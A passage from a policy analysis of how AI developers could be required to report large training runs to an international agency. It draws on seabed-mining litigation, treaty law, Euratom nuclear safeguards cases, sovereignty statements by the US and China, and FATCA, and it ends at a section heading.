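A similar rule for AI would make the developer responsible for its report and the sponsor responsible for having and enforcing an adequate law. If a developer deceived a diligent government, only the developer would be in breach. Other states would get less assurance than from a declaration whose accuracy the government guarantees, but governments might be more willing to sign.

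The Authority can fine a contractor or, for serious and persistent violations, suspend or end its contract. Contractors can also sue the Authority, and one first did so in 2026. The case followed an April 2025 executive order in which Donald Trump told US agencies to facilitate seabed mining in international waters under American law. The United States has never joined the convention. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, then announced that it would mine through a US subsidiary, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). Another of its subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), had held an exploration contract with the Authority since 2011.

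The Authority opened an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations and told NORI in March 2026 that it was under scrutiny. NORI sued in June and asked the Chamber to suspend the inquiry. The Chamber's interim order of 18 July, described in ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026), let the inquiry continue but told the Authority to follow due process, explain its questions and give NORI reasonable time to answer. The Chamber said it would review only whether the procedure was fair, not how the Authority used its discretion.

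Nauru, the company's sponsor, also took part. The Authority asked the Chamber to withdraw its invitation to Nauru for the interim stage, but the Chamber refused, according to the full order, ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026). So even where a company reports directly and sues in its own name, its government can take part in the dispute.

The speed of such a case would matter to an AI agency. The Chamber took 43 days to issue its interim order, which is quick for a court but nearly half of a 100-day training run. While the case was pending, the Authority advised its technical commission to stop considering NORI's request to extend its contract, because the Chamber's president had asked both sides not to take steps that could undermine an order. A treaty that let developers sue should therefore require them to keep filing reports and admitting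 inspectors while a case is pending.

NORI kept its contract. The Authority's council extended it in July after finding that the company had met the criteria, but again failed to finish the rules for commercial mining, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). Eastwood, Chung and Samsonova, in *UNCLOS Articles 137 and 139*, attribute companies' growing interest in the American route partly to this delay. (Eastwood represented NORI in the case.)

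The American route is advancing. The US ocean agency NOAA certified the US subsidiary's exploration application, and conservation groups sued on 30 September because NOAA had not published the relevant documents, according to Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The Metals Company said in November that it expected a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)). The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* reported in October that the areas companies have claimed under American law already rival the Authority's licences in size.

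The contract bound NORI but not its American sister company. Companies accept the Authority's conditions because they want exclusive mining rights, and the Authority lost leverage when the United States offered a substitute. An AI agency would start with less leverage, because a developer with its own data centre needs nothing from an international body to train a model.

A state outside an AI treaty would also have fewer obligations than the United States has at sea. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that customary law still requires the United States to prevent pollution from seabed mining and assess its effects in advance. No comparable custom requires states to report training runs. But every data centre on land is in some state's territory, so governments can police training runs more easily than mining in the middle of the Pacific.

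### When courts apply a treaty without a statute

A treaty provision has direct effect if a court can apply it to private parties without a national law that repeats it. The European Court of Justice established this for European Community law in 1963, when a Dutch importer, Van Gend en Loos, challenged a customs duty. The court required the provision to be clear, unconditional and not dependent on further national measures. A clause such as "Developers shall notify the agency 30 days before any run above 10^26 FLOP" might pass this test. A clause such as "Parties shall take appropriate measures to ensure that developers report" would fail, because it leaves the measures to governments. Euratom's rules for nuclear operators show that direct legal force can work in practice, though only among states that have agreed to it.

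A treaty worded to bind companies can do so on its own only if the country's constitution makes treaties part of domestic law. In monist states, a ratified treaty becomes part of national law without a separate act. The Dutch constitution gives the same effect to published decisions of international institutions if their content can bind everyone. In dualist states such as the United Kingdom, a treaty does not change anyone's domestic duties until parliament legislates. The same article could therefore bind a developer in Amsterdam but not Google DeepMind in London. Even a monist state would normally need a statute to set penalties.

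The United States is between the two. Its constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but courts apply a treaty directly only if it is self-executing, meaning it was designed to work as domestic law without further legislation. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to enforce a judgment of the International Court of Justice because the treaties it relied on were not self-executing. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Court said that the Chemical Weapons Convention creates obligations only for states and has no domestic force without implementing legislation. American lawyers also generally accept that a treaty cannot create a federal crime by itself. A reporting duty backed by criminal penalties would therefore need an act of Congress.

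This requirement could also make an agreement easier to reach. A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, whereas a statute formally needs only a majority in each chamber and the president's signature, although Senate rules often raise the Senate threshold to 60 votes. *International AI Institutions* notes that US policy has been moving from treaties towards nonbinding agreements. Even under a nonbinding agreement, Congress could bind developers by statute, but other governments would have no treaty to invoke if Congress later repealed the statute.

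### Later decisions by the agency

The reporting threshold will probably have to change as training methods improve. If the agency lowered it from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, would an American developer have to obey?

The closest precedent is a lawsuit over methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol banned it in developed countries from 2005, except for critical uses that the parties approve at their meetings. In March 2004, they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes, of which 7,659 could be newly produced. They added that governments should take existing stocks into account. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) permitted the full amount of new production. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued because it believed large stocks made much of this production unnecessary.

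The group lost in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the parties' decisions were political commitments and not law that American courts could enforce. It gave the example of a treaty to save fuel whose member countries later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. Nobody would think that the agreement had changed American law. Treating such decisions as law would mean that Congress had handed lawmaking to an international body, or that a treaty could change without the Senate's consent.

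The ruling came from an appeals court, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether Congress may give an international body's future decisions the force of law. One judge, Harry Edwards, agreed with the result on the narrower grounds that the protocol did not make the decisions binding in national courts and that the decisions filled gaps in the protocol instead of interpreting its terms. Cotter (2008) argues that the ruling itself violates the separation of powers. The argument has some merit, since Congress had told the EPA to allow exemptions only as far as the protocol permits.

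Congress could avoid the problem by authorising an American regulator to adopt each new threshold through its own rule. The developer would then be obeying the regulator. Rulemaking takes time, however. The EPA proposed its methyl bromide rule five months after the parties' decision and finished it four months later. In nine months, a developer could complete two 100-day runs under the old threshold. The statute could reduce the effect of the delay by setting a deadline for the regulator or by starting with a threshold low enough to remain useful for several years.

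### Searches of private premises

The US Constitution also protects companies against unreasonable searches, and a treaty cannot remove this protection. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 therefore requires the government to obtain a warrant if an owner refuses to admit international inspectors. For a routine inspection, the government can obtain an administrative warrant without suspecting wrongdoing if it chose the site under a neutral inspection plan. For a challenge inspection, which follows another state's accusation, it needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause.

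The same rules would suit declared data centres but make it harder to investigate hidden runs. A judge could approve scheduled visits to every site above a certain size. To search an undeclared site over its owner's objection, the government would need evidence of a crime, so Congress would have to make it a crime to conceal a reportable run. An accusation from a foreign government that refused to reveal its sources might not persuade the judge. Reporting statutes can help by requiring data centres to keep electricity and usage records, because large unexplained consumption could be evidence of a hidden run.

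### China

China's constitution does not specify how treaties rank against ordinary laws. Under a 1990 law on concluding treaties, important agreements, including those that differ from Chinese law, need ratification by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 requires the state to take appropriate measures to carry out its treaties, but carrying them out must not harm sovereignty, national security or the public interest.

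Chinese courts have applied some commercial treaties directly, such as the UN convention on sales of goods. But when a treaty requires companies to report to the authorities, China normally uses domestic rules. For example, its cabinet, the State Council, issued regulations on controlled chemicals in December 1995, more than a year before China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The State Council could probably act just as quickly to require developers to report training runs. Its regulations can impose fines, but only a law can create new crimes. A developer would also need permission to send the report abroad, since Chinese law restricts companies from giving data to foreign authorities. The security exception in the 2023 law would give the government grounds to refuse in a sensitive case.

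### Four ways to oblige a developer to file

A developer can file directly with an international agency even if the treaty does not bind it. National law can require the developer to send its report straight to the agency, and can let a national regulator fine it for failing to do so. The choice between direct filing and state declarations therefore does not depend on the scholarly dispute over whether treaties can impose duties on companies. The other ways to obtain the reports are contracts, conditions on chips or market access, and voluntary promises.

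| Route | Why the developer files | Who can act against a breach | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty and national statute | National law requires it | National regulators and courts | Developers in states that do not join |
| Contract with the agency | It signed in return for a benefit | The agency, by withdrawing the benefit | Developers that do not need the benefit |
| Condition of chip supply or market access | It wants the chips or customers | The state that controls them | Developers with other chips or markets |
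| Voluntary undertaking | It made a public promise | Mainly customers, investors and the press | Any developer that withdraws |

A national statute is the strongest route for developers in participating countries because it covers all of them and can impose fines or prison sentences. However, it depends on the legislature.

A contract needs to offer companies a benefit comparable to the exclusive rights that the seabed Authority grants. The agency could offer time on publicly funded computers, or a certificate that insurers and large customers demand. A government could also make a contract with the agency a condition of a national training licence, but most of the pressure on companies would then come from the licence. The contract would still be useful for setting out the reporting format, confidentiality terms and how disputes are settled. Ryngaert notes that such contracts also protect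 companies, because no single state can change international law on its own.

Conditions on the supply of AI chips can work without the consent of the developer's home state. Scher and colleagues want a coalition to restrict exports of AI chips and the inputs for making them, and to pressure outsiders with sanctions. A milder version would make filing a condition of each export licence, and a buyer that hid a run would lose its next delivery. But chips already delivered would keep working, and export controls do not cover an American developer that buys chips for a data centre in Texas. The state that makes the chips would also control the scheme, so other countries might see the agency as a tool of that state's trade policy.

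Voluntary commitments can start at once and are useful for testing forms and procedures. They may also have some legal force. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, so a developer that publicly promised to report every large run and then hid one might face a case. The commission would have to show that the promise mattered to customers, and it is uncertain whether it could do so when the promise concerns confidential filings to an international agency. A company could also avoid future liability by publicly withdrawing its promise.

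The strongest approach would combine a statute in each participating state that requires direct filing with conditions on supply or market access for developers elsewhere. In the United States, only such a statute and a court challenge to it could settle whether the agency's later decisions can bind developers automatically. In China, the implementing regulation would have to say whether companies may file with the agency themselves. Deep-sea mining may provide earlier evidence of the value of contracts. If The Metals Company receives its US permit and can sell the minerals while its subsidiary keeps its contract with the International Seabed Authority, AI developers would have little reason to fear losing a contract with an international agency whenever a major state offered them an alternative.

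## Euratom: operators that declare directly to a supranational body

A treaty can create a body whose rules bind companies directly, so that its members do not each need to pass a reporting law. The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, has worked this way since six countries founded it in 1957. It now has the same 27 members and institutions as the European Union. Companies that run reactors and fuel plants in these countries declare them to the European Commission, which inspects the facilities and can penalise the companies.

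### Duties and powers in the treaty

Article 77 of the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) requires the Commission to satisfy itself that nobody diverts nuclear material from the use its holder declared, and that the Community keeps its safeguards commitments to other countries and organisations.

Article 78 requires anyone who sets up or operates a nuclear installation to declare its basic technical characteristics to the Commission. Under Article 79, operators must keep records from which the Commission can account for the material. They must also tell their national authorities about anything they send to the Commission under these articles. The government therefore knows about the filing but cannot edit or withhold it.

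Under Article 81, the Commission consults a government before an inspector's first assignment on its territory, but not before later ones. Inspectors have access at all times to the places, data and people they need. National officials may accompany them but must not delay them. If someone opposes an inspection, the Commission asks the President of the European Court of Justice for an order, and the President must decide within three days. In urgent cases, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards. Because the Commission has no police of its own, the national authorities must then ensure that the inspectors get access.

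If inspectors find an infringement, Article 82 lets the Commission set the member state a deadline for ending it and take the state to court if it misses the deadline. Article 83 lets the Commission act against the company itself. It lists four sanctions, in order of severity:

- a warning;
- the loss of special benefits, such as financial or technical assistance;
- up to four months under an administrator or board, which the Commission and the company's government choose together;
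- the withdrawal of some or all of the company's nuclear material.

The list does not include fines, which the Commission can impose on AI developers. The threat to withdraw material is credible partly because, under Article 86, the Community legally owns the plutonium and enriched uranium in civil use, and operators have only the right to use it. These direct sanctions are an exception within the treaty. For most other breaches of the treaty by a company, Article 145 requires the Commission to ask the member state to punish the company.

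The first reporting rules, the Euratom Commission's *Regulation No 2* (1959), took up two pages including the form. Operators of existing plants had three months to declare them. Operators had to declare a new plant in the month before it started up or received its first nuclear material, whichever came first, and at least 15 days ahead. On the form, they gave details such as a reactor's power and annual fuel consumption, and named someone who could answer further questions. If the owner was based outside the Community, the local managers had to file.

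The rule for foreign owners is still in force, but it would work less well for AI. A fuel plant's manager can count what is in the building, but a data centre's manager may not know what a foreign customer's chips have computed.

### The rules since 2025

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) replaced rules from 2005. Article 3 begins, "Operators shall declare to the Commission", and most of the other duties follow the same pattern. The main deadlines are:

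| What the operator sends | When it is due |
|---|---|
| Preliminary declaration of a new plant | As soon as the main design options are clear |
| Full declaration of a new plant | At least 200 days before the first nuclear material is due to arrive |
| Major change to a plant's purpose, type or layout | On the decision, and at least 20 days before work begins |
| Programme of activities for the coming year | By 15 November |
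| Programme for a physical stocktake | At least 40 days before the stocktake |
| Inventory change report | Within 15 days of the end of each month |
| Physical inventory listing and material balance report | Within 30 days of the stocktake |
| Notice of a larger export | At least 8 working days before packing |
| Special report on a possible loss | As soon as the operator becomes aware of it |

The operator of a larger plant sends its preliminary declaration to the member state as well as the Commission, so that both can ask for changes while the plant is still being designed. The Commission's inspectors have six months to comment on a declaration, and the operator then normally has 30 days to answer their questions. The operator has three weeks to answer questions about the accounts.

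The Commission also writes rules for each larger plant after consulting the operator and the government. These rules specify where the operator measures the material, how often it takes inventory, and which seals or cameras are necessary. An AI agency could use the same method to decide which logs and electricity meters it needs at a particular data centre, instead of writing one rule for all data centres.

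Operators must take stock every calendar year, with no more than 14 months between stocktakes. They must also file a report every month, even if nothing has changed, unless the Commission has agreed to a longer interval. A missing report is therefore a breach. Large AI developers could similarly be required to declare each month that they have started no reportable run. This would take almost no effort, and a developer that hid a run would have to make a false statement instead of staying silent.

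The monthly reports are due about two weeks sooner than the IAEA's reports from states, but they would be too slow to serve as the main source of information about training runs. The advance notices are a better model. The 200-day rule would suit data centre construction, counted back from the delivery of the first chips instead of the first nuclear material, and the export rule would suit individual runs.

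Companies that only handle or trade nuclear material also have duties. Carriers may accept it only in exchange for a signed receipt that states the quantities, and brokers must keep contract records for at least five years after the contracts expire. The nearest equivalent in AI would be companies that rent chips and sublet them. Their records would help the agency find the developer behind a large rental.

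### What governments still do

National governments have kept several functions. For example, each non-nuclear-weapon state that has accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol names a representative for every nuclear site on its territory. The representative, who may be a person or a company, sends the Commission a description of the site and updates it by 1 April each year.

The representative must collect the information and send it on time. The operators remain responsible for its accuracy and completeness, and the state for buildings on the site that do not involve nuclear material. This division would also make sense for a large data centre campus, where the developer could be responsible for the halls it uses and the government for neighbouring buildings where someone might hide chips.

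Governments can also report on behalf of small users. A national authority may combine several holders of small quantities and file for all of them, provided that together they have no more than one "effective kilogram". This unit gives more weight to material that is closer to weapons use. For uranium enriched to at least 1%, the formula is:

effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × (enrichment)²

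One effective kilogram equals 625 kg of uranium at 4% enrichment (1 ÷ 0.04²), which is typical of reactor fuel, and about 1.2 kg at 90%, which is typical of weapons. Euratom combines direct filing by large operators with collective filing for small ones. An AI treaty with a low threshold could also use collective filing for university groups and start-ups.

### How the reports reach the IAEA

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. Euratom's non-nuclear members, including West Germany and Italy, already admitted the Commission's inspectors and wanted the IAEA to rely on them. The Soviet Union objected that this would let a group of allied countries inspect itself. The IAEA also had to assure the rest of the world that these countries were not building weapons, and it could hardly do so using measurements it had not checked.

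The compromise was an agreement between the IAEA, the Community and its members without nuclear weapons, which the IAEA published as INFCIRC/193. Its number in EU law is 78/164, but it entered into force on 21 February 1977, as the European Commission notes in the 2025 regulation. Operators send their reports to the Commission, which checks them and reports to the IAEA. The IAEA then verifies Euratom's findings, partly by taking its own measurements.

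As a result, inspectors from both organisations visited the same plants, often to do the same work. In April 1992, the IAEA and the Commission agreed on a New Partnership Approach to reduce duplication. They would plan inspections together, share instruments and laboratories, and where possible send one inspector for a task instead of two. Each kept the right to draw its own conclusions. The arrangement saved money, but it made the two sets of findings less independent, since a faulty shared instrument could introduce the same error into both.

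Euratom is therefore a precedent for direct filing with a regional body. The global agency still receives its reports through an intermediary, the Commission, which does for Euratom's members much of what a national authority does elsewhere. Countries outside the region did not accept the Commission's assurances, even though it was independent of any single government. They would probably be no more willing to accept an American or European regulator's assurances about AI.

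### The lost pallet at Lingen

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990) describes the mistake behind the best-documented sanction, which happened at a fuel plant in Lingen, Germany. On 8 May 1990, staff of the operator, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, took one box of uranium from a pallet and left the pallet, with three full boxes still on it, next to some empty containers. Three days later, another employee assumed that the three boxes were empty too, replaced their radiation labels with labels marking them as empty, and loaded them onto an ordinary lorry. The boxes travelled by air from Luxembourg to Seattle and then by road to the parent company's plant in Richland.

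A routine radiation check in Richland revealed the uranium on 15 May. The seals showed that nobody had removed any of it. Advanced Nuclear Fuels told the Commission the next day.

The boxes weighed 147 kg in total and held uranium enriched to 2.7% and 3.95%. Even if all of that weight was uranium, the formula gives only 0.19 effective kilograms, far below the general threshold of one effective kilogram for announcing an export. The company broke the notice rule only because the Commission's individual rules for the plant also covered smaller exports. It also broke the rules on records. A general threshold for training runs could similarly miss cases that matter at a particular site, so the agency would need the power to set a lower one there.

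The Commission accepted that the export was unintentional but considered a warning too mild. It put the plant under administration for four months, for safeguards only. The administrators could see all documents and give instructions to managers and staff. The German government agreed to the choice of administrators in a letter of 15 August (European Commission, 1990), and they began work on 21 August.

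The company sued on 6 October. Under Article 83, an appeal suspends a sanction unless the Court orders otherwise. The European Court of Justice ordered immediate enforcement on 7 December, two weeks before the administration was due to end (*Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH v Commission of the European Communities*, 1990). The delay did little harm because the company had not objected to the administration running its full term. The Court upheld the sanction in 1993. An AI developer that did object could use such a suspension to finish a training run, so a treaty on training runs should keep sanctions in force during an appeal unless a judge suspends them.

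The case also shows a weakness of direct filing. Advanced Nuclear Fuels could not report an export it did not know about, and neither could the lorry driver, who thought the containers were empty. The recipient discovered the error through its own check. The European Court of Justice noted in its order that the company had learned of the loss from others. It also noted that the plant had received more than 350 consignments since 1979 and returned the empty containers without a similar mistake.

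### Sellafield and later warnings

The Commission's dispute over Sellafield in north-west England, where the state-owned company British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL) reprocessed spent reactor fuel, was longer and harder to resolve. In 2004, the Commission ordered the British government to make nuclear waste storage there comply with Euratom's rules. Energy Commissioner Loyola de Palacio said BNFL had broken the rules on accounting for material and giving inspectors access, according to The Irish Times' *EU warns UK to clean up Sellafield or face fines*.

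The British reply was due on 1 June. Mahony reports in *Commission to take UK to court over Sellafield* that de Palacio dismissed it as a draft without a clear timetable or money, and that the Commission decided to take the United Kingdom to court. Although the company had a duty to report, the Commission still had to put pressure on the British government, which owned the company and would have to pay for the repairs.

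The European Commission has also used its power over the operator. Its *Commission Decision of 15 February 2006* (2006) warned BNFL's subsidiary British Nuclear Group Sellafield that its accounting and reporting were inadequate. The subsidiary had four months to make changes and another six to prove that they worked, according to The Irish Times' *Sellafield told its accounting 'not good'*. The Commission did not find that anyone had lost or diverted material. A year earlier, the accounts had shown nearly 30 kg of plutonium as unaccounted for, but the environmental news site edie reported that this did not directly prompt the warning.

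The Commission repealed the decision on 3 August 2009, according to its Polish summary of the repeal, *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 3 sierpnia 2009 r* (2010). By then it was presumably satisfied that the accounts had improved. The warning had lasted three and a half years, although the original timetable had allowed ten months.

The Commission took control of safeguards at Lingen after a single mistake but only issued a warning over systematic problems at Sellafield. One explanation is that four months of administration could fix how Lingen handled containers but not the accounts of an enormous, ageing site. Withdrawing Sellafield's material would have been even less practical, since few other places could have stored it safely. An AI agency might also find it impractical to impose severe sanctions on a developer that governments and thousands of companies depend on.

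The European Commission still uses warnings. In *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802* (2021), it warned a Portuguese research centre that had not declared its technical characteristics correctly and on time and had no reliable accounting system. The centre had three months to report what it had done about these failures. The case is minor, but it confirms that the duty to declare also applies to public institutions.

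### What the Commission's evaluation found

The Commission completed an evaluation of the 2005 rules in 2022. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision approving a Commission Regulation (Euratom)* (2023), it concluded that the rules had largely achieved their aims, and efficiently, but had become less effective as technology and the nuclear industry changed. For example, the rules did not deal properly with the dismantling of old plants or with underground waste repositories. The Commission also recommended lighter reporting for less sensitive material and more use of digital technology.

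Eighty-five operators and 23 national authorities contributed, and their views generally matched the Commission's. This is useful evidence that companies can tolerate direct filing, but weaker evidence that the system would catch a determined cheat, because the Commission was assessing its own work and the operators were assessing rules they have to follow.

Euratom's slow pace of reform would be a serious problem for AI, because a FLOP threshold would need to be revised more often. The Commission proposed new rules in December 2023, EU governments approved them in the Council in February 2025, and some of the new reporting forms will not apply until October 2028, six years after the evaluation. The previous main versions of the rules date from 1959, 1976 and 2005.

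Governments also influence what companies have to report. The European Commission proposed notices for transfers of nuclear equipment and technology subject to agreements with other countries, but the final regulation covers only nuclear material. Since the Council has to approve these rules, member states can limit what the Commission learns without changing any individual company's report.

### What Britain had to rebuild

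Britain left the EU and Euratom in January 2020, but Euratom's safeguards applied there until the end of that year. Until then, British operators reported to the Commission, and Britain relied on the Commission's inspectors and accounts. Britain had to replace these arrangements with a national system.

Parliament passed the Nuclear Safeguards Act in June 2018, and detailed regulations followed in 2019. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which already supervised safety at nuclear sites, became the safeguards authority. It had to recruit and train inspectors and build a computer system for the operators' reports. Britain also bought the safeguards equipment that Euratom had installed at British sites.

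Britain also needed new treaties. In 2018 it signed its own safeguards agreement and Additional Protocol with the IAEA, replacing agreements that included Euratom. It also concluded nuclear cooperation agreements with the United States, Canada and Australia, because these countries require safeguards on the nuclear material and technology they export. British operators now file with the national regulator instead of Euratom, and the regulator submits the state's declarations to the IAEA.

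The change took almost four years from Britain's notice of withdrawal in March 2017, even though the country had an experienced nuclear regulator and industry. A state that left an AI agency might have no office capable of taking over. It would be better prepared if developers had to send their government a copy of every filing. This would go further than Euratom's duty to tell the government that a filing exists. The copies would maintain a national record, but not the expertise needed to check it.

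### How much a global AI agency could copy

Euratom's members share a court, and their national authorities enforce its orders. The United States and China share no such court, and neither is likely to let an international judge decide within three days whether inspectors may enter one of its data centres. Without a court that can order entry, the agency could still receive reports from developers, but it would need the host government's help whenever a developer refused an inspection.

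Checking the reports would be harder, because inspectors cannot weigh a finished training run as they can weigh plutonium. The agency would also lack Euratom's strongest sanction unless it owned the chips or could make their supplier stop deliveries.

European developers could nevertheless report to a global agency through the Commission, as nuclear operators do. Developers already have to notify the Commission of their largest models, so the extra work would be small if the agency asked for similar information. The Commission would need permission to pass the notices on, as Article 32 of the nuclear regulation gives it for the IAEA. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators in other countries under confidentiality agreements but does not mention an international agency, so the EU would probably have to add a clause like Article 32.

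## Sovereignty objections to filing with a foreign or international agency

Euratom's members agreed by treaty that an outside authority could demand reports from their nuclear companies. Governments that reject such an arrangement for AI usually appeal to sovereignty, which can mean at least four different worries:

- An outside body would exercise public power over companies on the state's territory.
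- The state would lose control of facts that matter to its security.
- Other countries could hold the state responsible for a false filing that it had never seen.
- Rival states could influence the agency and use it against the state's companies.

A shorter reporting form would help a government that worries about secrets, but not one that objects to foreign officials questioning its companies at all.

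### What the US government has said

The United States has rejected international control of AI several times since September 2025, when White House adviser Michael Kratsios did so at the UN Security Council. *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic commentary from the Lexington Institute, interpreted his message as saying that the UN would not dictate American AI policy. UN envoy Gill replied that the UN was not trying to regulate AI and that regulation would stay "in sovereign jurisdictions", according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*.

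Kratsios repeated the rejection in New Delhi in February 2026. He argued that people could not benefit from AI if "bureaucracies and centralised control" governed its adoption (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented "real AI sovereignty" as the alternative and promised American technology to allies. In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg offered partner countries "innovation sovereignty", meaning the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

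Kratsios told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development or constrain it with a new global structure (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). The US statement quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) makes clear that his warning against a "drift toward global governance" covered international dialogue in general. Donald Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his position even with Xi Jinping's.

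None of these statements mentions a register of training runs. An agency that only received notices would not control anyone's research, so the administration could accept one without contradicting itself. The administration has already agreed to exchange information about AI incidents with China. But a register with compulsory filing and inspectors would be very close to what Kratsios rejected. State declarations would be easier for Washington to accept than direct filing by companies, because the US government would decide what to send.

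### What the Chinese government has said

China supports an international institution but insists on sovereignty. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative asks AI suppliers to respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The initiative also supports discussions within the UN on an institution to govern AI (Akin Gump's *Global AI Governance Initiative*). The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* of July 2025, as posted by China's consulate in Düsseldorf, also lists national sovereignty among its principles. Another text the ministry issued that year puts "sovereign equality" first among five principles and explains it as the right of every country, whatever its size or wealth, to develop AI.

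Much of the sovereignty objection concerns who makes the rules. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in December 2024 that a small number of countries should not determine how the world governs AI (China Daily, *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide*, 2024). On 23 September 2026, Fu defended each country's right to choose its own AI technology, criticised exclusive "small circles", and called for a framework with broad consensus and the UN as its main channel (Xinhua). China would therefore probably object to the schemes by Belfield and by Trager and colleagues, in which a coalition denies chips or trade to countries it has not approved.

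China has also founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more, mostly from Asia and Africa, joined soon afterwards (SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*). The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not the United States or any EU country.

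Under its agreement, as described by the international lawyer Magliveras (2026), WAICO deals only with civilian AI. It is meant to match supply with demand among its members, help them build capacity, and coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards. None of the functions he lists involves collecting reports from companies or inspecting them. WAICO's standards could give members a common reporting form, but a register would need a new mandate.

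Russia was the firmest in insisting that dialogue should be between governments. Its deputy ambassador told the Council this in September, and said that states should decide nationally how to keep AI under human control (Xinhua). Direct filing by developers with an agency would not fit this model. China has not explicitly ruled out such filings, but its emphasis on sovereignty and its treatment of American audit inspectors suggest that it would want to authorise them.

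### Public power over private companies

A government that lets an outside agency demand reports, question employees and punish false answers gives away functions that normally belong to the state. Voters can replace a government whose regulator behaves badly, and companies can sue the regulator at home, but both have much less influence over an international secretariat. The secretariat could also expand its role informally. If it kept asking why a developer had not run a certain safety test, developers might adopt the test to avoid trouble, even though no legislature had required it.

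Supporters of direct filing can reply that a state would consent by joining the treaty and passing the necessary statute, and could later withdraw. Within its constitutional limits, the state could also let only its own regulator and courts impose penalties. Companies already answer to foreign authorities when they do business abroad. American developers, for example, notify the European Commission.

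The reply is less convincing if a state has no practical way to refuse. The United States, which now objects to outside control of its AI companies, has used its financial markets to make foreign banks and auditors answer to American authorities.

### Swiss banks and the American tax authority

The US Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010 was meant to stop Americans from hiding money abroad. It requires foreign banks to identify accounts held by American taxpayers and report them to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. If a bank refuses, 30% of certain payments it receives from the United States, such as dividends and interest, goes to the IRS.

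Many banks could not comply without breaking privacy or secrecy laws at home. The US government therefore offered other governments two types of agreement.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient of the bank's report | The bank's own government, which forwards the data | The IRS |
| When the IRS normally gets the data | By 30 September of the following year | By 31 March of the following year |
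| Who follows up serious errors | The bank's government, after the IRS notifies it | The IRS can question the bank directly |
| Data on accounts in the United States | Some, in the reciprocal version | None |

Most countries chose Model 1. A smaller group, including Japan and Hong Kong, chose Model 2, and Switzerland signed its Model 2 agreement in February 2013. Concern for sovereignty favoured direct filing in the Swiss case, because Model 1 would have required the government to collect clients' data and hand them over automatically, which it was not yet willing to do for any country. Under Model 2, banks reported existing clients by name only if the clients consented. For the others, they reported only the number of accounts and their total value.

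To learn the clients' names, the IRS had to send a request to the Swiss tax administration, and the clients could appeal to a Swiss court. These requests depended on a 2009 amendment to the US-Swiss tax treaty, and the US Senate did not approve the amendment until July 2019. So for the first five years, the IRS could see how much money the unnamed clients had but could not use this procedure to identify them.

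Swiss banks also needed protection from prosecution. Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code forbids anyone in Switzerland to perform official acts for a foreign state without permission, with a penalty of up to three years in prison. A bank employee who gathered evidence for the IRS might have broken this law, so the agreement gave banks permission in advance. Article 271 also covers acts for other foreign organisations, so a developer in Zurich might need similar permission to answer an AI agency's questions.

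Switzerland now plans to move to Model 1. It signed a new agreement in June 2024 and expected at the time to apply it from 2027, after parliamentary approval. By then Switzerland was exchanging bank data automatically with about a hundred other countries, so its main reason for avoiding Model 1 no longer applied. The new agreement will also give it data on accounts in the United States. The Swiss case suggests that a government's preferred channel for AI reporting depends on what it would have to do itself and what it would get in return.

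The deadlines in the table favour direct filing, since the IRS receives data six months earlier under Model 2. Model 1 also gives governments 18 months to resolve a bank's serious failures before the bank loses its protection from the 30% deduction. In that time, a developer could complete five 100-day training runs.

### American inspectors and Chinese audit papers

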